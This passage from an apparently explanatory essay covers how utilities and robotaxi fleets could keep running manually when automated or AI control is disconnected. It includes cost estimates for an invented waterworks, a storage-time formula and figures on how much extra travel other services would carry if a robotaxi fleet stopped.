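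The nearest public equivalent is a November 2018 exercise in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had utility crews restart a small isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while a mock attacker kept interfering. It was a serious test of recovery, but it lasted a week and used a grid built for the purpose, so it is weak evidence of how a real grid would fare over three months.

There don't seem to be any published estimates of what the three-month target would cost an operator either. The invented waterworks gives a rough idea, if its labour costs $40 an hour and a PLC $3,000:

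| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice: 50 people, one eight-hour shift each quarter | 1,600 hours | $64,000 a year |
| A full set of spare PLCs | 40 × $3,000 | $120,000 once |
| Staffing 12 stations by hand for 90 days | 25,920 hours | About $1 million per crisis |

These sums leave out new cables, duplicate servers, fuel, chemicals and the difficulty of finding 50 people. Rebuilding a network that shares everything with head office could easily cost more than everything else combined. Practice, however, amounts to less than one full-time job, and the works could start practising next month.

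A private company may skip even that preparation, because it bears only part of the loss when service stops. Colonial lost some revenue and paid a ransom, but drivers who couldn't get to work bore their own losses. This is a good reason for governments to require the preparation or help pay for it, at least where many people depend on one supplier.

### A service that has no drivers

A waterworks employee can drive to the pumping station and turn the pump on by hand, but a robotaxi can run manually only if a person gets in and drives it. Each of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles covered about 1,300 miles a week in February 2026. At city speeds that is around 80 hours of driving, so Waymo would need about 6,000 drivers working 40-hour weeks to replace the software.

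Remote driving would not help either, because it needs the links that isolation removes. The cars could perhaps keep driving themselves along fixed routes, as they might after losing their bookings. This would isolate the cars, but the AI would still be driving them. If the aim is to keep a city moving after it has lost confidence in the driving model, "manual" operation has to mean people driving other vehicles.

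Robotaxi companies plan mainly to stop safely. For some services, stopping is enough for a while, because customers can live on what is in store:

*time before customers run short = amount stored ÷ amount used per day*

If a town's tank holds a million litres of water and the town uses half a million a day, it has two days to repair its pumps. That time can shrink quickly if people start using more, as happened with fuel when the Colonial Pipeline shut down and drivers along its route rushed to fill their tanks. A power grid stores very little compared with what it delivers, so it has to keep running.

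A taxi service can't store rides in advance to cover a disconnection. Passengers can postpone a trip to the cinema, but not a trip to dialysis or a night shift at the hospital. To stop safely, the cars also have to get out of the way, which those in San Francisco and Wuhan did not always do.

The harm to a city when its robotaxi fleet stops depends on the fleet's share of travel. If robotaxis carry 5 of every 100 trips, the other services have to carry about 5% more, which a busy bus network might absorb. If robotaxis carry 40, the others have to carry 67% more, with fewer drivers than the city used to have. A city could work out how many extra trips its buses and taxis can absorb and limit the robotaxi share accordingly, or pay to keep drivers in reserve. It would also have to decide beforehand which passengers get priority, because the dispatch system that could put urgent trips such as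 dialysis appointments first may be disconnected too.
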